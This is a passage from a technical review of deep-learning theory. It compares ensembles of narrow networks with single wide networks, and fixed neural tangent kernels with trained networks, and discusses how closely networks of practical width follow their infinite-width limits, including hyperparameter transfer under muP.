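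Outside the Gaussian case, the equality is an approximation whose error shrinks roughly as 1/n. For ReLU neurons and a new input at a right angle to the example, the infinitely wide model predicts 0.318, while models of width 100 predict about 0.325 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.09 between seeds. A gap this small is easy to miss in experiments. Dern and colleagues averaged 10,000 ReLU models with 200 neurons each, trained on six examples, and saw no difference from the infinitely wide model. They did see differences when ReLU neurons barely outnumbered the examples or the training points were very close together. They attributed these to numerical instability, but some of the difference may be real bias.

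With a ridge penalty, which discourages large output weights, the ensemble and the joint model differ even at the training input. With penalty λ, a model whose kernel at the example is Θ predicts Θ/(Θ + λ) there. For the two kernels 0.5 and 1.5 and a penalty of 0.1, the separate models' predictions average 0.885, and the joint model predicts 0.909. The ensemble behaves like the joint model with a larger penalty, here about 0.13. With a penalty of 0.01, the gap falls to 0.003. Dern and colleagues prove that the gap between the infinite ensemble and the infinitely wide model grows at most in proportion to λ, so the two remain nearly equivalent under weak regularisation. Stopping training early has a similar effect to a ridge penalty, which is why the ensemble in the first example lagged.

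### What the disagreement between members measures

If the average of many narrow models is the infinitely wide model, then the variance between members is the expected squared change in a member's prediction if we replaced that member with an infinitely wide model. Dern and colleagues conclude that disagreement within an ensemble measures the effect of extra capacity and is not, in general, a conventional measure of uncertainty.

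In the Gaussian case the variance does have a conventional interpretation. For D training examples and width n, it is

(Gaussian-process variance at x) × (squared size of the fitted function)/(n − D − 1).

The first factor is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with kernel K, so members disagree most where the data constrain the prediction least. With ReLU neurons, the pattern of disagreement across inputs differed substantially from this variance. Even in the Gaussian case, the disagreement vanishes as n grows, while uncertainty due to missing data should remain. By contrast, when networks start training from a random function, the spread from that function persists at any width under kernel scaling.

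The formula also lets us compare an ensemble with a single model that has the same total number of neurons. With 12 training examples, four models of width 200 have 5% more variance than one model of width 800. Four models of width 20 have 2.4 times the variance of one model of width 80, though both widths are still above the interpolation threshold. Splitting the neurons among separately trained models therefore adds little variance unless those models are close to the threshold.

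Dern and colleagues compared ensembles with single large networks, using three-layer networks trained on 12,000 examples of California house prices. These networks could fit the training data at a width of about 80. Large ensembles of narrower networks differed clearly from a single large network. The difference shrank once the members were wide enough to fit the data, though the transition was less sharp than for random features. Ensembles of networks of width 256 had about the same test error as single networks with the same total number of parameters.

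Contrary to their theory, two large ensembles trained from different seeds agreed with each other more closely than two large single networks did. They suspected that large single networks are less stable to train, but did not investigate. Another possible explanation is that the number of parameters in these networks grows as the square of the width, so a single network with as many parameters as the ensemble is much narrower than the members' combined width and should have higher variance.

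### Four ordinary networks or one four times as wide

Dern and colleagues set out to explain a result from *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022). The paper compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one network four times as wide on CIFAR-10. It used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted class probabilities and the correct answer. The ensemble and the wide network both scored 0.084 on the standard test set and 0.210 on a newer test set collected in the same way.

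The ensemble and the wide network also tended to improve on the same images. Abe and colleagues measured how much each improved on a single ResNet-18 for every image. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the standard test set and 0.76 on the newer one, about as high as they would expect between two ensembles of equal accuracy. This supports interpreting disagreement as an estimate of what more capacity would do.

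The experiment did not hold the number of parameters fixed. A network four times as wide has about 16 times as many parameters, while four networks have four times as many. The ensemble matched a single network about four times its total size, which favours small networks if memory is the constraint.

Abe and colleagues also tested the common belief that ensembles cope better with shifted data, meaning data unlike their training data. Among single networks, accuracy on the original test set closely predicts accuracy on shifted data. Ensembles followed the same relationship, so their advantage on shifted data was what their better accuracy on ordinary data would predict. However, according to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Zhang and Bottou found in 2023 that an ensemble of small networks substantially beat one larger network on shifted data,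 though the two did about equally well on ordinary data, and a 2025 study reached the same conclusion with matched training steps. The dispute is unresolved, and the answer may depend on whether the single network misses features that some ensemble members find.

### Evidence for splitting, and a bias that averaging leaves

*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) compares single networks with ensembles that have the same total number of parameters. In its best-known comparison, one WideResNet-28-10, an image network with 36.8 million parameters, reached 80.60% accuracy on CIFAR-100. An ensemble of sixteen networks, each a quarter as wide, reached 82.52%, making about a tenth fewer errors.

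They found the same advantage in VGG networks and in transformers that translate German into English, at every budget except a few of the smallest. The advantage remained when they tuned the training settings separately for each network size. Tuning reduced the best number of members for the image networks, since good regularisation mainly helped the large networks. As the budget grew, the best number of members and the best size of each member increased.

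A follow-up by the same group, Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, explains much of the pattern. They measured the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct class. If that probability has mean μ and variance σ² over seeds, an ensemble of M networks has an expected log loss of about

−log μ + σ²/(2μ²M).

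If the probability that networks assign to the correct class has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the log loss is about 0.254 for one network, 0.227 for an average of eight and 0.223 for an average of infinitely many. Most of the gain from averaging comes from the first few members, and the loss then levels off at a value that depends on the members' size. Lobacheva and colleagues found that larger networks gained less from averaging. They suspected that insufficient regularisation was the cause, but did not rule out that wide networks differ less from each other.

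Bordelon and Pehlevan, however, found a bias that averaging could not remove. In 2023 they trained eight six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at each of several widths, using mean-field scaling, and averaged the outputs at each width. The averages of wider networks still did better on both training and test data. Part of this bias arises because narrow networks learn more slowly. The difference in speed is roughly proportional to 1/n, except at widths below about 100. When they rescaled time to correct for speed, the training curves of the ensembles coincided. They attribute the slower learning to a change of order 1/n in the average kernel, which would slow an ensemble in addition to the lag in the first example of this section.

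Vyas and co-workers likewise found that widening feature-learning networks usually helped more than averaging them, as described in the section "How close networks of practical size are to their infinite-width limits". In the digit experiments of Geiger and colleagues, however, the error of an average of 20 networks hardly changed as width increased beyond the interpolation threshold.

### Counting parameters

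These results conflict less than they seem to. For a network with several hidden layers, the parameter count P grows roughly as n², so one network of width 1,000 has about as many parameters as 16 networks of width 250. Suppose a trained network's initialisation variance is c/n, where c is a constant. The single network has variance c/1,000. Each small network has variance c/250, so averaging 16 of them gives c/4,000, a quarter of the single network's variance.

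The finite-width bias, by contrast, grows as the networks get narrower. If the average prediction at width n differs from that of the infinitely wide network by b/n, where b is another constant, the bias is four times larger at width 250 than at width 1,000, and its square is 16 times larger. The table shows four ways to divide the same number of parameters among networks when c is 10. The excess error is the variance plus the squared bias.

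| Networks × width | Variance | Squared bias if b = 10 | Excess error if b = 10 | Squared bias if b = 50 | Excess error if b = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| 4 × 500 | 0.0050 | 0.0004 | 0.0054 | 0.0100 | 0.0150 |
| 16 × 250 | 0.0025 | 0.0016 | 0.0041 | 0.0400 | 0.0425 |
| 64 × 125 | 0.0013 | 0.0064 | 0.0077 | 0.1600 | 0.1613 |

If the bias is small, 16 networks have less than half the excess error of one, but if it is large, splitting never helps at this budget. Splitting can help when the budget is 16 times larger, enough for one network of width 4,000. With b = 50, four networks of width 2,000 then have the lowest excess error, 0.0019, compared with 0.0027 for one network and 0.0031 for 16 of width 1,000. The squared bias falls faster with width than the variance does, so as the budget grows, the best ensemble has more and larger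 members. Chirkova and colleagues measured this pattern.

The calculation assumes that the bias is unrelated to the infinitely wide network's errors. If narrow networks make larger versions of the same errors, the error added by the bias falls only as 1/n, and splitting helps less often. The bound that Nitanda and colleagues proved for merged mean-field networks has the same two parts, and merging more networks leaves one of them unchanged.

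Splitting a random-feature model into smaller ones gives no advantage because its parameters grow in proportion to its width n. Sixteen models of width 100 have the same total size as one of width 1,600, and if the variance is c/n, both have a variance of c/1,600, so splitting has no benefit to offset its drawbacks. In *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a fixed total number of random features and the best ridge penalty for each case, the error rises with the number of members, so one large model is always best. Their calculation assumes that the features behave like Gaussian ones.

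How much splitting a network raises the error depends on the amount of data. Ruben and colleagues divided 1,024 random features among different numbers of models and trained them on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Splitting hardly changed the error while each model had many more features than there were examples, but the error rose noticeably once each model had fewer features than examples. For models that small, the values Ruben and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10 imply that ten times as many total features cut the error by about 21% if they all go into a single model, and by about 11% if both the size and the number of models grow by √10. If only the number of models grows, the error levels off.

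Ruben and colleagues suggest that a deep ensemble can beat a single network of equal size only through feature learning, because deep networks become kernel methods in the lazy limit. But the theorem concerns independent random features, and a deep network in the kernel regime has far fewer neurons than parameters. The variance of its kernel falls as P^(−1/2) instead of 1/P, where P is the number of parameters, so splitting the parameters among several networks could reduce the variance even without feature learning.

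### Language models and the limits set by data

For language models, the answer depends on whether text or computing power is scarce. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied scarce text by training on a fixed amount of it with strong regularisation. The excess loss of an ensemble of M models fell at a rate close to 1/M. Beyond a certain total size, several small models did better than one large model of the same total size. Three models together had a lower loss than the level at which the loss of single models flattened out as they grew.

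No ensemble of random-feature models can beat the infinitely wide model with the best ridge penalty. Kim and colleagues suggest that feature learning may allow other ensembles to do so. If the text supports several sets of features, a single model may learn one of them while separately trained ensemble members learn others. An infinitely wide network trained on random batches can also depend on the order of the data. In both cases, averaging removes some variance that remains when the model is widened. The level for single models is extrapolated from a fitted curve, so the comparison is less certain than one between two trained models.

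When developers can increase computing power and training text together, large single models tend to outperform ensembles. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compared ensembles with larger single models, first at the same total number of parameters and with the same training data, then at the same total training compute. Most ensembles had a higher loss in both comparisons, although the gap generally narrowed. The second comparison puts ensembles at a further disadvantage because their members split the training compute, so each is smaller than the single model and trained on less text.

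Whether ensembles beat a single wide network can depend on the range of widths compared. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) simulated training on a fixed amount of data. When single models could be at most 256 wide, widening was better at small budgets and ensembling was better at larger ones. When single models could be up to 4,096 wide, the widest one had a lower loss at large budgets than ensembles of up to 32 models of width 256. An experiment that stops widening too soon can therefore favor ensembles, so a fair test has to widen the single model until its loss levels off.

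## Whether a fixed kernel can match a trained network

Kernel regression with the NTK has no variance from random initialisation, which gives it an advantage over any single network, but it cannot adapt its similarity scores to the data. Whether a trained network performs better therefore depends on whether it gains more from adapting those scores than it loses to initialisation variance.

### Exact kernels against networks on CIFAR-10

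*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared three ReLU architectures with their exact kernels, using 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images. One was fully connected, with three layers of width 2,048. The other two were convolutional, with eight layers of 512 channels, and differed only in the last step. The flattened version keeps every image position separate, while the pooled version averages each channel over all positions, so its output hardly changes when the image shifts.

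For each architecture, they computed the infinite-width kernel and solved the regression exactly, with a tuned ridge penalty. Computing the pooled kernel took about 1,200 GPU hours, because it compares every pixel of each image with every pixel of every other image. To match the theory, they trained the basic networks with squared error, a small constant learning rate and no weight decay. The table gives test accuracy for networks with kernel scaling.

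| Architecture | One network | Average of 64 networks | Regression with the NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 60.7% | 71.3% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.6% | 85.2% | 77.0% |

The fully connected network trailed its kernel by 12 points. Averaging networks closed the gap, so almost all of it came from initialisation variance. Centring alone raised a single network to 51.7%, which suggests that the untrained function f₀ caused nearly half of the gap. The pooled network beat its kernel by 3.6 points, and averaging widened the lead to 8.2. Since the lead grew when variance was removed, variance can't explain it, and the averaged pooled network must have learned a better function than the kernel regression.

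A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, but the infinite-width kernel of a flattened network, which has no pooling, is the same as if each position had its own filter. Lee and colleagues tested this by shifting the test images. A wide flattened network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrower network with 128 channels and weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly.

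A learning rate above η_critical and weight decay, both common training choices, broke the match with the kernel, as the theory predicts. Each typically raised accuracy by one or two points. In the flattened network, weight decay combined with early stopping raised accuracy from 60.7% to 75.9%, nine points above the kernel. The fully connected network reached only 55.4% with all three changes and was still less accurate than its kernel.

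Better data preparation also improved the kernels. ZCA whitening, which evens out how much the images vary in different directions, raised the pooled kernel's accuracy from 77.0% to 83.2%, within one or two points of the pooled network with the same preprocessing. With flipped and cropped copies of the images added, the best kernel of this architecture reached 84.8% and the best network 86.7%. These were plain networks, though, and the single ResNet-18 in the 2026 BatchEnsemble comparison reached 94.1% on the same data set.

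The best kernel was the covariance K, which corresponds to training only the output weights. It usually matched or beat the NTK in these experiments, which counts against the view that the NTK explains why training all layers works well.

The experiments also help explain the low accuracy that Chizat and colleagues found for linearised networks. Lee and colleagues trained a linearised pooled network for more than ten million steps, but it still correctly classified fewer than 90% of its training images and only about 70% of the test images. Solving the infinite-width equations exactly gave a test accuracy of 77.0%, closing much of the gap to the ordinary network's 80.6%.

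### How fast the error falls with more data

A comparison at one data size can mislead, because the ranking may change with more data or different settings. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, instead measured how fast the test error falls as the number of training examples D grows. They fitted the formula

error = A (1/D + a)^β,

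where a allows for an error floor that more data cannot remove. A larger β means that the error falls faster.

They used convolutional networks with kernel scaling, so that the networks and kernels share an infinite-width limit, and trained both with the same procedure. One task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of artificial images that resemble CIFAR-10. The other was to tell odd from even digits in SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The last column shows how much more data it takes to halve the error on the first task, ignoring the floor.

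| Learner | β, dogs or horses | β, odd or even house numbers | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 0.28 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 0.22 | 26 times as much |
| The network's own kernel before training | 0.185 | 0.19 | 42 times as much |

A difference in β matters more than a fixed gap in accuracy because it makes the network's advantage grow with the amount of training data. This also fits the kernel's reputation for doing well on small data sets. On the dogs and horses, the network had no lead over the infinite-width NTK at small data sizes, but on the house numbers it led even at those sizes.

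The result held for networks a quarter as wide and 16 times as wide, for training on all the data at once, and for training without momentum or early stopping. The learning rate mattered more. Tripling it raised β to 0.333, and dividing it by 10 lowered β to 0.262. With a learning rate 1,000 times smaller, β was 0.204, close to the 0.213 of the infinite-width kernel. Much of the network's advantage therefore depended on steps of practical size, even though the standard learning rate was already below η_critical. On a small artificial task, where Vyas and colleagues could reduce the learning rate until the results stopped changing, the network still beat both kernels. They couldn't feasibly repeat the image experiment at several widths, so it is unsettled whether the advantage remains with very small steps.

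With 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell as the width grew, then rose towards the error of the infinite-width kernel. A moderate width was best, as in the experiments of Geiger and colleagues, because wider networks move into the kernel regime.

### When the kernel changes

If a network beats its starting kernel because the kernel changes, we should be able to see when the useful change happens. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They stopped ordinary training at some epoch, replaced the network with its linearisation around the current weights, and trained only that linear model from then on. The linear model's final error shows how good the kernel was at the switch.

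The kernel taken from the network after only three or four epochs of training had at most a third of the starting kernel's error. Kernels from epochs 30 to 90 matched the fully trained network. The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs, then more slowly at a steady rate. This early period also determined which valley of the loss the network would end up in. Two copies of a network trained on different data orders from the end of this period reached the same valley, whereas copies that split earlier did not. Ordinary training at a very low learning rate also beat linearised training when the switch came in these first epochs, so large steps were not the only cause of the difference.

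Vyas and colleagues disputed that the kernel's change slows down in any important sense. In their experiment, the kernel hardly improved for the first half-epoch. Its error then fell as a power law, a straight line on logarithmic axes, until the network fitted 95% of its training data at epoch 32. On ordinary axes, a power law looks like a fast start followed by a slow drift. An error falling as t^(−0.3) would drop by a third between epochs 1 and 4, and by another third between epochs 4 and 16. The two sets of measurements are compatible, but those of Vyas and colleagues rule out the idea that the kernel forms in a few epochs and the network then merely fits the data with it.

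Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, compared networks' kernels before and after training by using them in a maximum-margin classifier, which separates two classes with the widest possible gap. The tasks were to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits and CIFAR-10's cats and dogs. The trained kernel was much more accurate for fully connected networks on the digits and convolutional networks on the cats and dogs. For convolutional networks on the digits, the starting kernel was already good. Trained kernels were generally less sensitive to small shifts, rotations and zooms, and larger learning rates produced better kernels. For much of training, the classifier built on the kernel was more accurate than the network the kernel came from, though the network eventually caught up.

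A kernel method can match a trained network if it gets its kernel from that network. Vyas and colleagues confirmed this by training a network on D images and then fitting its final kernel to the same D images, which gave nearly the same error as the network. But no single kernel, even a trained one, reproduced the network's rate of improvement. Kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images had exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097, partly because such kernels already do well with few examples. The kernel also kept improving as the network that produced it saw up to a million images.

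Vyas and colleagues also added the second-order term to the linearisation around the starting weights, but the error still did not fall at the same rate as the network's. This is evidence against theories in which a first correction to the fixed kernel is enough, at least for these networks and data sizes.

### Why a fixed kernel needs so many examples

The theory of kernels explains a gap in the rate of learning most clearly when the target depends on a single direction in the input space. Suppose each input is a list of d = 100 numbers, spread evenly over a sphere of radius 10, and the target is

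y = z³ − 3z, with z = u·x,

where u is an unknown direction of length 1. The term −3z removes almost all of the part that a linear function could fit, so the target is essentially of pure degree 3. The number z behaves like a standard Gaussian.

*When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) points out that the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth is rotation-invariant. Its score for two inputs depends only on their lengths and the angle between them, so it treats u like any other direction. To fit a cubic along u, it must be able to fit one along every direction. In 100 dimensions, the functions of pure degree 3 form a space with 171,600 dimensions, and the cubics for different u spread evenly over it.

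A kernel prediction is a weighted sum of D functions k(x, xⱼ), one for each training input, and the targets affect only the weights. These functions span at most D of the 171,600 dimensions, so on average they capture at most D/171,600 of the target's variance. With 10,000 examples, that is about 6%. In general, a part of degree k takes up about d^k/k! dimensions, so the kernel needs on the order of d^k examples. Ignoring the factor k!, that is a million examples for d = 100 and k = 3.

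*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* gives the full theorem. With far fewer than d^(k+1) examples, a linearised network learns only the best degree-k polynomial approximation to the target. If the target is not a polynomial, some error remains whenever the number of examples grows only as a fixed power of d.

A network can instead start by estimating u, which takes only 100 numbers to describe. The labels contain enough information to do this. The target exceeds 2 only when z exceeds 2, so we can estimate u by averaging the inputs with labels above 2. There are about 228 of these among 10,000 examples. Their average has a component of 2.37 along u and a perpendicular component of length about 0.64, so it points within about 15 degrees of u. A cubic polynomial in the input's component along this estimated direction explains about 80% of the target's variance, while the kernel explains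 6% from the same data.

The network's own requirement depends on whether gradient descent uses the labels as this calculation does. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) defines two numbers that describe the difficulty. The information exponent p is the lowest degree above zero that appears in the target as a function of z, which is 3 here. The generative exponent g is the smallest information exponent that we can get by first transforming the labels. Here g is 1, because keeping only labels above 2 creates a linear part. For polynomials, g is 2 if the function is even and 1 otherwise.

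The table uses the rates collected in *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so the actual numbers are larger.

| Method | Examples needed | For d = 100 and the cubic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rotation-invariant kernel | d^k | 1,000,000 |
| Gradient descent, each example used once | d^(p−1), at least d | 10,000 |
| The same, with a smoothed loss | d^(p/2), at least d | 1,000 |
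| Gradient descent, each example used twice | d^(g−1), at least d | 100 |
| Best known methods | d^(g/2), at least d | 100 |

Using an example twice helps because the first step shifts the neuron's weighted sum on that example by an amount proportional to its label y. At the second visit, the slope φ′ depends on the shifted sum, so the gradient contains a nonlinear function of y. This can have the same effect as the cut-off at 2. The step must be large enough for the shift to matter, and *From Information to Generative Exponent* shows that the information exponent again governs training at smaller learning rates. This may be related to why the network lost its advantage at very low learning rates in the experiments on dogs and horses, though those images are far from satisfying the theory's assumptions.

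Recent theorems show that networks can learn from close to the optimal number of examples. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) gives a gradient-based procedure for training a one-hidden-layer network to find u. For any generative exponent g, it needs about d^(g/2) examples, or d if that is larger. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) extends such results to targets that depend on several directions.

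Much of this theory concerns narrow networks, but Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, let the width grow in proportion to the number of examples and input dimensions. One gradient step on the hidden layer can learn at most one direction, and only if the target has a linear part. With the right step sizes, a second step on the same examples can find directions along which the target has no linear part, while a second step on fresh examples cannot. Unlike ordinary training, their procedure trains the layers one at a time, as many proofs in this area do.

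### A proved separation

In *Regularization Matters*, Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved a gap between a fixed kernel and a trained network on a classification task, using the standard loss with weight decay. The first two coordinates of an input determine its class. They are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) for the first class and (0, 1) or (0, −1) for the second. The other d − 2 coordinates are random signs. Four ReLU neurons, one for each of the four points, are enough to separate the classes.

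For inputs of dimension d, every predictor that the NTK can build from up to about d² examples misclassifies at least a constant share of new inputs. The kernel spreads its weight over infinitely many random features and can fit the training data using the noise coordinates. The network with the lowest regularised loss has an error of at most order √(d/D) when trained on D examples, so a number of examples proportional to d is enough. If d is 10,000 and we ignore constants, the network reaches 10% error with a million examples, while the kernel still misclassifies a constant share of new inputs with a hundred million.

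The theorem describes the best network, which gradient descent might not find. Wei and colleagues proved that a form of gradient descent with added noise reaches the lowest regularised loss in a polynomial number of steps for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, but they did not prove this for finite width. The task also doesn't show that every infinitely wide network is at a disadvantage, since networks under mean-field scaling can still find directions in the infinite-width limit.

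### When the kernel does well

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and this is the main reason that kernels do better in practice than the d^k rule suggests. Most of the variation in a photograph lies in its smooth, large-scale patterns, which also determine most of the label. Ghorbani and colleagues modelled this with inputs that vary more strongly in the d₀ directions that matter than in the rest. If the variance in those directions is r² times larger, the kernel behaves as if the dimension were

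d_eff = the larger of d₀ and d/r².

For d = 100, d₀ = 10 and r² = 10, the effective dimension is 10, so the kernel needs on the order of 1,000 examples to fit a cubic instead of a million. It needs no training to find the relevant directions because the inputs already vary most along them.

"When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?" (2020) compared a network with one hidden layer to its kernels on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. On the original pictures, their accuracy was similar. When noise was added to the fine detail of both the training and test pictures, which makes the inputs vary more evenly in all directions, the kernels' accuracy fell quickly and the network's fell much less.

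The fixed kernel removes the variance caused by random initialisation, which was enough to beat single fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. It can also compete on small training sets, but the network improves faster and overtakes it as the training set grows. The kernel needs the important directions to stand out in the inputs, because it can't learn them from the labels.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

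Recent work has changed how researchers explain the gap between kernels and trained networks more than it has changed which performs better. In November 2025, St-Arnaud and colleagues still gave the 2020 summary of the evidence, that NTKs often beat finite fully connected networks and usually lose to convolutional ones. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) starts from the poor performance of the infinite-width NTK and argues for finite-width kernels that depend on the data and on training time. It applies them to neural fields, networks that represent a single image or scene as a function of position.

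*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) bounds the test error using the kernel at the trained weights instead of the kernel at initialization, without assuming infinite width or small movement of the weights. Unlike bounds based on a fixed kernel, these can reflect a fall during training in the number of directions that matter.

*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows that deep networks of finite width with smooth activation functions can follow their infinite-width NTK closely enough to inherit its guarantees. These guarantees are minimax-optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst-case rate over a given class of targets. This is compatible with the separations above, because another method can still do far better on targets within the class that have special structure, such as those that depend on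 one direction.

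## How close networks of practical size are to their infinite-width limits

Trained networks outperform fixed kernels as data grow, so the mean-field limit, in which hidden layers keep learning, is the better candidate for describing networks of practical size. Because nobody can train an infinitely wide network on millions of photographs, researchers train networks of increasing width and check whether their behaviour stops changing.

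### Agreement across widths

Vyas, Atanasov and co-workers ran this test in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). They used the maximal-update parameterisation (μP), which extends mean-field scaling to deep networks. In the main experiments, networks were trained on each example only once, or on freshly altered copies of it, so memorising the training set could not affect the comparison. The table gives the width n at and above which the loss curves nearly coincided.

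| Data | Network | Length of training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (artificial small images) | ResNet-18 | one pass | 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet-18 | four passes with heavily altered images | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text) | transformer with four layers | one pass | about 4,000 |

These widths are within the range that developers use. The largest GPT-3 model, from 2020, has a width of 12,288.

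Two networks can have the same loss but make mistakes on different images, so Vyas, Atanasov and co-workers also compared the score that each network gave to the correct answer on individual test examples. They used the widest network as a stand-in for the infinite one, and the narrower networks' scores got steadily closer to its scores as their width increased.

The networks' internal activity was also similar across widths. In the last block of the ResNets, the neurons' weighted sums followed a Gaussian distribution before training and a clearly non-Gaussian one afterwards, but the trained distribution was almost the same at every large width. The mean-field picture predicts this, whereas in the kernel limit the distribution would have stayed Gaussian. The similarity scores between inputs also converged as width grew, as did the transformers' attention matrices, which record how much each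 word draws on the others.

The agreement depended on the scaling. Vyas, Atanasov and co-workers trained four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under both scalings, matched so that they behaved identically at width 128. Under kernel scaling, wider networks trained more slowly and their kernels aligned less with the target. Because kernel scaling reduces feature learning as the width grows, networks need to be much wider before their behavior stops changing with width.

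Shrinking differences between successive widths do not prove that a limit exists. If the first doubling of the width changed the loss by 1, the second by 1/2, the third by 1/3 and so on, the changes would fade while their sum grew without bound. To check this, the researchers fitted the training losses on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 to

loss(n) = loss(∞) + C/n^β.

The fit was excellent, and β was well above zero, which supports a finite limit. But β differed between the tasks and was far from 1, the value that expansions in 1/n predict for every task. The first correction to the limit describes untrained and briefly trained networks, but not these networks late in training.

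### Where the agreement breaks down

On CIFAR-5m the agreement lasted for the whole run. On ImageNet and text, narrow networks followed the wider ones at first and then fell behind, and this happened later for wider networks. How wide a network must be to resemble the infinite one therefore depends on how long it trains.

Averaging several networks at each width separated variance from finite-width bias. Three networks were enough to remove most of the variance on ImageNet. For narrow networks, the remaining bias was much larger than the variance, so a single wide network beat an ensemble of narrow ones. The gap was larger on the harder tasks.

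To see where this bias comes from, they trained small networks in the kernel regime on a quadratic function of five inputs. An ensemble there learns almost as if it were one model with the average kernel of its members. If λₖ is an eigenvalue of that average kernel and sₖ is the share of the target along its eigenvector, the loss after training time t is

Σₖ sₖ e^(−2λₖt).

The eigenvalues hardly changed with width, but the share of the target along each eigenvector did. In narrow networks, more of the target lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, where learning is slower.

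For example, suppose a kernel has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1 at every width. A wide network has 90% of the target along the fast eigenvector, and a narrow one has 80%. At t = 0.5 their losses are 0.42 and 0.48, a difference of 13%. By t = 5 both have learned the fast part, and the narrow network's loss of 0.074 is twice the wide network's 0.037. The relative gap grows late in training, as it did on ImageNet and text. Averaging more narrow networks does not help, because their average kernel still has more of the target along the slow eigenvector.

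The kernels of the trained ResNets on CIFAR-5m showed the same pattern, with nearly identical eigenvalues but different shares. However, CIFAR-5m is the task where narrow networks lost the least performance. Vyas, Atanasov and co-workers did not do this analysis on ImageNet or text, so the explanation is untested on the tasks where the bias is largest.

Repeated passes over the same data weakened the agreement further. On 200,000 images from CIFAR-5m, the training loss still depended on width even among the widest networks, although the test loss no longer did. When the researchers gave half of 50,000 training images wrong labels, some ensembles of narrow networks did better on test images than ensembles of wide ones.

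### Tuning a small model to train a large one

The mean-field limit has one established practical use, which is choosing hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the size of the starting weights. Finding good values takes many training runs, which would be too expensive for the largest models. If the best values converge as width grows, a developer can search for them on a narrow model and copy them to a wide one.

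Hyperparameters tuned on a small network can be copied to a larger one only if the developer expresses them in the right units. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a constant c that multiplies a sum of n independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. If performance is best when the result has a typical size of 2, the best c is 0.2 for n = 100 and 0.02 for n = 10,000. Copying 0.2 to the larger problem makes the result ten times too large. If the developer instead writes c = α/√n and tunes α, the best value is 2 in both cases. μP applies this kind of rescaling to the initial weights and learning rate of every layer.

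In a 2022 study, researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10. Under the standard parametrization, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between width 256 and width 8,192. Under the maximal update parametrization (μP), it stayed nearly constant. The researchers then tuned hyperparameters on small models and used the same values for large ones.

| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Result with copied settings | Comparison |
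|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 40 million parameters | 4 million | median BLEU score 35.33 (higher is better) | 35.00 after tuning the large model directly at equal cost |
| BERT-large, 350 million | 13 million | test loss 1.683 | 1.731 with published settings |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 40 million | validation loss 1.98 | 2.03 with published settings |

The search for the GPT-3 settings took 7% as much compute as one full training run. The resulting model did about as well overall as the published version with 13 billion parameters, but did worse on some tests. The comparison is imperfect because the new model used more precise arithmetic than the baseline and, as the team found afterwards, the baseline used a different type of attention by mistake. The BERT result has a simpler control, in which the team copied the small model's settings without rescaling them and training diverged.

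Dropout and weight decay, which control overfitting, did not transfer because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The best initialization scale transferred poorly between depths. The small model also had to be at least about 256 units wide and four layers deep.

A learning rate can transfer successfully from a small model to a large one even when the small model is far from its infinite-width limit. A language model of width 256 is much worse than one of width 4,096, which is why people train the larger model. The best learning rate must therefore converge with width much faster than the network's function does. Yang, Hu and colleagues called this a theoretical puzzle and left it open.

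Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, offer a partial explanation. The largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel limits how large the learning rate can be. For deep linear networks (networks without activation functions), they calculated that this eigenvalue follows nearly the same path at every width under μP, but depends strongly on width under kernel scaling. Under μP, networks of different widths can therefore have the same largest stable learning rate even when their losses differ.

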